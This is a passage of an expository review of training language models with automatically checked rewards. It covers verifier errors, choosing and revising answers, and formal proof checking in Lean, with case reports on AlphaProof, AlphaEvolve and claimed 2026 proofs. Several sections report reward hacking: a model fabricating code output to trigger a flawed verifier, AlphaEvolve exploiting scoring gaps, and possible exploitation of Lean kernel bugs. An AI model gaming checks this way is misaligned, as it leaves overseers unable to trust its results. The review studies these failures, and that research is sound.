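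This reply weakens the AIME evidence more than the other evidence. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. They also manually checked the reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Wen and colleagues' measure showed less benefit on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva. It also depends on a model judge, though they ran the judge several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

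### What later work adds

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a model can make real progress even as its pass@256 falls. A model that solves a problem in one of eight attempts probably has about a 12.5% chance per attempt, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts almost certain. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. Such updates become more common as training goes on. In a 20-pass run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. On two hard benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

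During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, hence the overall decline. Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. GRPO as described above would not update the model on such groups. Their version scores a wrong answer −1, so it can make failed attempts less likely and leave more probability for other responses.

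*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems that the base model rarely solves, where the model can settle on a common wrong approach before it samples the rare right one. But training doesn't always cause such losses. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with about a billion weights through 13 stages of training. Its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts.

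Bangera and Gupta still interpret this as better use of existing knowledge. They trained simple detectors to find planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and the detectors worked about equally well at every stage. Pass@256 alone can't distinguish a new ability from a higher success rate. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%, so a problem the base model could already solve occasionally would look newly solvable.

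A model can also seem to gain a new ability when it has only become more reliable at each step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probabilities of the steps in a long solution multiply. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. Practice on shorter problems could produce this improvement without teaching the model any new kind of step.

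Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the cleanest test in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlling all of their models' training data. They pretrained small models (100 million weights) on artificial problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

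On the kinds of problems the models had already seen, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose consistently, by up to 42 percentage points, when the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations. These problems were just beyond the pretraining range, and the base model still solved them occasionally. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard.

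Pretraining also limited how well the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to problems with the same arithmetic but a different setting. The gains didn't carry over when the new setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but when it made up 1%, performance improved on even the hardest problems in that setting.

This experiment largely reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues mostly tested subjects that pretraining covers heavily, and in those subjects Zhang and colleagues also find that training only makes a model more likely to reach answers it could already reach. Checked rewards can extend what a model can do, but only if the pretrained model can already do the basic steps and sometimes succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also points out that models usually produce no right answer to reinforce on the problems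 that most need a new approach.

### When random rewards work

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. On these figures, the correctness of the rewards accounted for only about a quarter of the 29.1-point gain.

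The result didn't carry over to Llama and OLMo models, which improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random and wrong rewards helped the Qwen model but not Llama.

One explanation is contamination, where the model had already seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training could have helped the Qwen model recall answers it had already seen. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), accuracy on a newer benchmark rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. This suggests the model had learned to present its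 answers in the expected format.

Contamination explains why the model had something to recall, and clipping may explain why random rewards would bring it out. A word with a 90% probability can never reach the upper limit of 1.2 times its starting probability, because that would be 108%, but it can fall to the lower limit of 0.8 times, where the downward push stops. Random pushes therefore don't quite cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already does most. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style like computer code, and Shao and colleagues argued that clipping strengthened this habit.

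Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unsettled. They cite two objections from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), that the clipping effect is too small and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a broader explanation, in which the question itself prompts useful behaviour and some random updates happen to reinforce it. When the questions were random text, the outcome depended sharply on whether they came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

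The gains from rewarding wrong answers have a simpler explanation. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked supposedly wrong answers from the earlier work and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had marked an equivalent expression as wrong. Zhu and Kang removed the right answers and trained the same Qwen model on the remaining wrong ones. It scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points below a copy trained on correct answers, and no better than a copy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

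The random-reward result therefore shows that comparing a model's scores before and after training can't measure what the checks contributed, especially on a benchmark older than the model. It doesn't show that checking is unnecessary. To measure the checks' contribution, researchers can compare the trained model with a copy trained on random or format-only rewards.

### How much error training tolerates

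Several groups have added known errors to a verifier during training and then tested the model with an accurate one. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped verdicts at random. Zhu and Kang put wrong answers in the answer key. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made the verifier accept any answer containing a particular word.

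| Error added to the verifier | Task | Score with the error, out of 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts on a question flipped together, 30% of the time | Python exercises | 87, against 89 without it | Plesner and colleagues |
| Verdicts on single answers flipped, 10% of the time | Python exercises | 86 at best, against 90 | Plesner and colleagues |
| Verdicts flipped for 40% of questions | Mathematics | 72, against 76 | Gupta and Joshi |
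| Wrong answer in the key for every question | Mathematics | 9 points lower | Zhu and Kang |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" accepted | Decimal arithmetic | 64, against 86 | Egashira and colleagues |
| Any answer containing "python" accepted | Decimal arithmetic | 0.6, against 86 | Egashira and colleagues |

Random verifier errors do little harm because they favour no particular kind of answer. If the verifier flips all the verdicts on a question, every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. When this happens 30% of the time, 70% of the updates push the right way and 30% the wrong way, which leaves 40% of the original signal on average. At 50%, no signal would be left. Plesner and colleagues saw losses of less than 1 point at error rates up to 20%, and a clear drop at error rates of 40% and above. But they tested on only 90 problems, and the margin of error at the 20% error rate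 allows for a loss of almost 3 points.

Flipping the verdicts on single answers does more damage than flipping them for whole groups at the same rate. With eight answers per group and a 10% error rate, flipping single answers puts at least one wrong verdict in 57% of groups, while flipping whole groups affects only 10% of them. Models also differ in how many wrong verdicts they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped verdicts, while a Qwen model of similar size still improved at 40%.

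False acceptances harm training more than false rejections. *Rate or Fate?* presents a theory in which the speed of learning depends on the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. Its experiments trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on programming problems. With that difference held at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. The score was 20.8 with a verifier that made no errors.

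Wrong answers in the answer key do more harm than randomly flipped rewards because the error is the same every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded errors it was already inclined to make. The drop in performance grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 with 100%. They also checked 600 items from a real dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 62% of them. Models trained on the uncorrected items were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

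The worst verifier errors are false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger, which lead to reward hacking. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. But progress stopped once almost every answer earned a reward, because there was little left to learn from. When the trigger was "python", the model stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

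The error rate at the start of training didn't predict this outcome. Few answers contain such a word at first, so the verifier can look almost perfect, but each answer that happens to use the word earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to use it again. False rejections are safer because the model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected right answers in a common mathematical format, the model dropped the format and eventually did about as well as a model trained with a correct verifier.

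This difference helps explain why mathematics has suited RLVR so well. In tests that Gupta and Joshi review, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accepted were correct. The checkers also rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers, but this kind of mistake is less harmful.

### From small open models to frontier training

The experiments with altered rewards hold a model's pretraining and questions fixed, so they isolate the effect of the verdicts on that model. It is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest models. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that train a model, and 44 of them use one from the Qwen family. The models rarely have more than 32 billion weights, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several important results come from a single training run.

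Experiments on small models could underestimate what checked rewards add to large ones. Wen and colleagues cite DeepSeek's observation that the method behind R1-Zero didn't work well on a 32-billion-weight model, although distillation did. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of verifier errors on long tasks in which a model takes many steps, though companies increasingly want models for such work.

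The tolerance for verifier error may not carry over to more capable models either. A model can't exploit a flaw in the verifier if it is too weak to produce the outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, so a flawed verifier that is safe for training a small model can be unsafe for a more capable one. Small-model experiments are therefore a poor basis for deciding how many false acceptances a frontier training run can withstand.

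## Experiments on choosing and correcting answers after training

After training, a model's answers can improve only through extra attempts or extra information. If a model writes a program that doesn't work, a developer can ask for fifty more programs and keep one, ask the model to criticise and rewrite its program, or run the program and give the model the error message. Each option uses extra computing, so a fair test compares it with fresh attempts that use the same amount.

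### Many attempts and one choice

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured pass@k, which it calls coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

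A bug counts as solved in these scores if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, which a developer facing a new bug may not have. The tests can also be wrong. For 11.3% of the bugs, the same program could pass on one run and fail on another.

Brown and colleagues had no reliable check for choosing among a model's answers to mathematics problems. They tried taking the most common answer, taking the answer with the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and weighting the vote by those scores. On 128 problems, increasing the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share of problems for which the chosen answer was right rose much less, from 40.5% to 41.4% with the method that improved most.

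Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with right answers to easier, grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. So the right answers were not mostly lucky guesses, and a better verifier could have used the reasoning to recognize them.

Majority voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, extra attempts make the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer. Voting also fails when the same answer appears in different forms. Suppose five attempts correctly find that a probability is one half, but two write 1/2, two write 0.5 and one writes 50%. If three others write 0.25, the wrong answer wins. Software that recognises equivalent expressions can fix this for numbers. The problem is much harder to fix for proofs and computer programs, since two correct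 ones rarely match word for word.

### Combining weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines up to 33 imperfect verifiers. Some are model judges that answer yes or no, and others are reward models. Weaver converts every score to a yes or no and discards verifiers that pass or fail nearly everything. It then estimates how accurate each remaining verifier is, gives the more accurate ones more weight, and picks the answer most likely to be right.

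Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers are each 90% accurate and err independently, they agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If one is 90% accurate and the other 60%, they agree only 58% of the time. By comparing many pairs, Weaver can estimate which verifiers are more accurate, provided that most do better than chance. It needs the correct answers to only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to set the yes-or-no thresholds and to estimate how often the model is right.

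In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets: competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), and two that cover many subjects (MMLU College and MMLU Pro).

| How the answer was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Single leading reward model | 72.7% |
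| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" to mean how far a method scores below perfect choice. Song and colleagues define the term differently. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver shrinks the gap by 14.5% on average, but the scores above imply a larger reduction, with the gap falling from 19.7 percentage points with majority voting to 4.2 with Weaver. The 14.5% may be a gain in percentage points, because they give the same figure for Weaver's improvement over a single answer.

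Weaver slightly outscored a single answer from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that averaged 86.7%, but it used up to 3,300 verdicts per question. A much smaller model trained to imitate its verdicts kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute to check answers.

The results show that weak verifiers can contain far more information than a simple average extracts. But the results also depend on careful preparation, since Weaver averaged only 79.4% when it kept all the verifiers. Three of the four sets are multiple-choice, which makes answers easier to compare than open-ended ones. Each added verifier helped less, partly because the verifiers shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also did poorly on olympiad-style problems, where right answers were so rare that a few false acceptances could outnumber them, as Bayes' theorem predicts.

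### Models choosing among their own answers

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a workshop paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Jain tested how well models pick out their own right answers to 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each problem. At least one answer was right for 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a right answer for only 36 (41.9%). Majority voting didn't close this gap because the answers varied too much.

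Jain also tested Gemini-3.5-flash and found that the stronger of the two generators had the larger gap, but two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend. On 86 problems, a stronger verifier from another model family raised the selection score by 3.5 percentage points (three more correct choices), while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 (two fewer).

The low scores also make it less clear how far the result applies to models that reason at length. GPT-5.4-mini's own choices recovered 36% of the possible gain from having eight answers. This implies that a single answer was right about 35% of the time, less than half as often as R1-Zero's on the 2024 AIME. The problem sets differ, but Jain's models may also have had little room to reason before answering. With more room, they might have caught some of the same mistakes.

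*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger support for using a different model as the verifier. The study covered 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from verifiers in other model families. A model accepted another's mistakes more often when the two models' solutions were more similar. Verification helped more in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

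A capable outside model can still be a poor verifier. In *SIEVE*, Kim used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to check grade-school mathematics answers from six smaller models. Gemini accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from one of the Gemma models. When the small models checked their own answers, none improved, and Qwen3.5-4B's score fell by 15.5 percentage points.

### Revision without outside feedback

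A model can also criticise its own answer and write a new one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this often made answers worse. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one revision and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one revision. The models couldn't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and asking them to review an answer could lead them to change it.

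The same work compared debate among several copies of a model with a majority vote among independent answers. When each method used nine answers, debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%. The extra computing improved accuracy, but debate used it less effectively than voting did.

Whether revision helps depends partly on how good the first answers are. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic. Let a be the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

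change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 17.4% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, for a gain of about 25.5 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose almost 14 points. Across 29 models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions and in 10 of 28 tests on grade-school mathematics.

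A poor first prompt can make revision look better than it is. In an earlier experiment on writing sentences that had to include certain words, revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without revising, and revision lowered its score to 75.1%.

Newer models can correct themselves well on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Finding such values can be hard, but a model can check proposed values by going through the conditions one at a time. Revision raised the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

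On difficult multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, so it gained little. These results fit the idea that self-correction works best when the model can carry out a clear check. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with an equal number of fresh attempts, so some of the gains may come from having a second try.

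### Revision with outside feedback

Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of a small amount of outside information. They kept the models and revision method the same, but used an answer key to stop revision as soon as an answer was right.

| Model and task | First answer | After two revisions without the key | With the key, up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
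| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

The experiment shows the value of knowing whether an answer is right. With the answer key, the models kept their right answers and tried again only when they were wrong. This can help even if a model's criticism is worthless. The common-sense questions have five options, so two random guesses among the untried options would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%, which accounts for most of its gain.

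Programs and proof checkers can give feedback without an answer key, and their messages often include details beyond whether an attempt succeeded. *OProver* (2026) includes a message from Lean about a failed attempt to derive a contradiction, which lists the available assumptions that x is at most y and y is at most 0. Both hold when x and y are 0, so no contradiction follows from them. The model can therefore tell from the message that it needs a different approach.

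It is less clear whether such messages work better than fresh attempts. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) reviews work by Olausson and colleagues, who found that repairing code often did no better than independent attempts using the same amount of computing. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), warns that simple before-and-after comparisons do not separate the effect of feedback from the effects of extra attempts, extra computing and corrected formatting.

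*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found that showing small coding models with fixed weights their failed programs without test results worked worse than asking for fresh programs. The useful information came from running the program and reporting how it failed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), however, found that fresh attempts beat repairs in small coding models, and that feedback hurt the smallest models' performance. Seeing a failed program may lead a weak model to repeat its mistake, even when the error message is accurate.

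These results are stronger evidence against repair than against outside checks, because fresh attempts also need tests to identify a working program. The tests can be useful even if the model never receives their messages.

For a more capable agent, feedback may save work without preventing mistakes. *ShannonProver* (2026) tested a system that writes formal proofs about cryptography with and without an extra description of the current state of the proof. Both versions made mistakes at similar rates on most kinds of problem, but the version with the description used much less of its budget on rejected steps. The comparison covered only statements that both versions proved, so it can't show whether the description made new proofs possible.

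### What learned self-checking changes

Current reasoning models often check their work before answering. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. These figures don't measure how well the checks worked. But *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without special training for reasoning could recover from mistakes that researchers had inserted into their reasoning. A model's own mistakes may be harder to catch, because it checks its work with the same habits that produced them.

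A separate self-check may add little because the model has already corrected many of its errors while reasoning. Suppose a model would make 40 mistakes in 100 answers but corrects 30 of them as it reasons. A second check can fix only the remaining ten, which the model has already missed once, so it may add nothing even though self-checking has removed most of the errors. Lu and colleagues also found that reasoning training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. This could be because models are biased towards familiar reasoning, or because the remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

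Models can be trained to check answers better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that models good at solving problems were still weak at verifying their own answers, and that teaching them to verify improved their reasoning. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a system that combines a trained verifier with repeated revision and search. With it, the company's M3 model exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on two sets of mathematical proof problems. Learned verification can therefore support very strong performance when no answer key is available at the time of use.

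These successes reduce the need for outside feedback more during use than in training. R1-Zero learned to recheck its work while training with automatically checked rewards, but could then do so without an answer key. A model still needs outside feedback during use when it lacks a fact, such as how unfamiliar software behaves.

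## Case reports from mathematics and algorithm search

Finished answers are easier to check in mathematics than in any other field. A program can confirm every step of a proof written in a formal language, no matter who or what produced it. Such a program can supply the reward in training, guide the search for a proof, or certify a finished proof. Only the first two uses can explain how an AI system found a result, because certification happens afterwards and gives people a reason to believe it.

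### How Lean checks a proof

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the classical definition of a formal proof, which goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". A program can check such a list line by line.

Lean, a programming language begun in 2013, uses a richer logic for the same job. Its creator, de Moura (2025), introduces it with odd numbers, and a complete example fits on two lines:

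```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem seven_is_odd : IsOdd 7 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as odd if some whole number k makes n equal to 2k + 1. The second line states that 7 is odd and gives the proof, which is the number 3 and an instruction to compute both sides. Lean accepts the proof because 2 × 3 + 1 is 7. If you change the 3 to a 4, the right-hand side becomes 9 and Lean rejects it.

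Longer proofs build on earlier theorems, many of them in a shared library called Mathlib. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small program called the kernel has to check every proof, however long, before Lean accepts it. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one checker takes only about 100 seconds to check all of Mathlib.

A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, so one right attempt in a million is enough if someone can pay for the attempts. No one has to read the proof to know that the theorem holds. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters.

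In 2026, AI agents found bugs in Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs. A model rewarded for accepted proofs could in principle learn to exploit such a bug, which would be a severe form of reward hacking. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to. He also supervised the AI model Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. That proof doesn't cover bugs in the software that runs con-leche, so de Moura recommends using it alongside a version in another programming language.

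### AlphaProof and training on Lean's verdicts

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used Lean as its training signal. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on it in November 2025, according to a timeline by the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean.

At each point in an unfinished proof, Lean displays what remains to be proved. AlphaProof's network takes this display as input, proposes possible next steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. Lean carries out each proposed step and returns either a new display or an error. The system searches the branches that look most promising, and when it completes a proof, training makes the network more likely to propose the steps in that proof. Each step subtracts a point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher.

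People had written far too few formal problems to train AlphaProof on, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million natural-language problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm. AlphaProof could still practice on a mistranslated problem by trying to prove or disprove it, and Lean could check either result.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. With a second system handling geometry, DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. Solving a problem took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

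For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations of the problem and trained on them before trying the original again. Lean can check a proof of any statement written in its language, including new problems that no answer key would cover, so training can continue while the system is in use.

AlphaProof is the clearest case of a checker producing a mathematical ability, though its network was first trained on a large body of text and code, and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. Later systems have passed its olympiad score.

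### AlphaEvolve and search against a score

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, uses the verifier only in the search and does not update the language model's weights. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. The language model receives some earlier candidates from a database, along with their scores, and proposes changes. The system runs and scores the changed program, and adds it to the database if it is good or usefully different.

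DeepMind's 2025 report on AlphaEvolve describes a search for ways to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can check the method by expanding its formulas and comparing all sixteen entries of the result with the correct ones.

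The candidates were search programs, scored on how few multiplications they reached. A program that got down to 50 multiplications scored better than one that got down to 55, even though neither beat Strassen's algorithm. This scoring provides the graded reward in Wei's list of properties.

A scoring program is easier to exploit than a proof checker. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited gaps in the scoring. For instance, a condition that should hold everywhere might be tested only at sample points, and a candidate solution could violate it between those points.

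### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Saving one multiplication in 49 compounds for large matrices, because one can split a matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, split each block the same way, and save at every level. A method that uses m multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices can then multiply n-by-n matrices in about n^(log₄ m) steps. The exponent is 2.807 for 49 multiplications and 2.792 for 48. Theorists had already reached an exponent of about 2.37 by other means, and many expected the true limit to be 2.

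On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. At that exponent, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows takes a billion steps instead of the schoolbook method's trillion, ignoring constant factors that can be enormous. Andreas Maier describes the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved that result. The November paper adds a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent, and a Lean formalisation of the exponent.

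A loop like AlphaEvolve's could in principle have produced the faster method, since running and scoring candidates is a fair test of speed. The other half of the result covers every possible method, including those nobody has written down, so only a proof could establish it. Maier describes Lean as being used for certification, and OpenAI has not disclosed Lean's role in its search.

### Yang–Mills theory

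Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with it for decades without knowing whether the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it does. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) describes how OpenAI asked outside experts to verify the result, explain it, check whose earlier work it used and decide how to release the material. The proof has a Lean version and a written version, and the written one is 1,147 pages long according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026).

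The committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross, relied on the computer to check the logic. According to a progress statement by Douglas and colleagues, its members were comparing the formal definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics in early November. They did this because the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", according to the 25 November statement *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

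The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. If a theorem asserts only the existence of a theory with properties X and Y, and a much simpler theory also has both, a flawless proof might be about the simpler one. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

So the result held, but a correct Lean proof was not enough to show it. Those statements describe only the review, so whether OpenAI's model used Lean while looking for the proof is also undisclosed.

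### The invariant subspace problem

An operator transforms the points of a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every operator has an invariant line. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space.

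On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that gives a counterexample. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers.

This counterexample is harder to check than a factor of a large number, because checking it means showing that none of infinitely many subspaces is invariant. But the argument is five pages long, short enough for specialists to read, so the formal version is a second check. The account doesn't establish whether the model had any help from a checker before the argument was complete.

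### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. If true, this would sharply limit how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

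On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

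They followed four questions to ask when somebody says a computer has checked a theorem, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

| Question | What could go wrong | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | A small slip makes it a different claim | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
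| Does the code compile? | Some file contains an error | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A changed definition makes the theorem trivial | Two independent tools found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | It exploits a bug in the kernel | Several independent checkers, con-leche among them, accepted it |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to check the full proof.

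*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. In the Yang–Mills case, by contrast, OpenAI supplied both the proof and the statement meant to test it.

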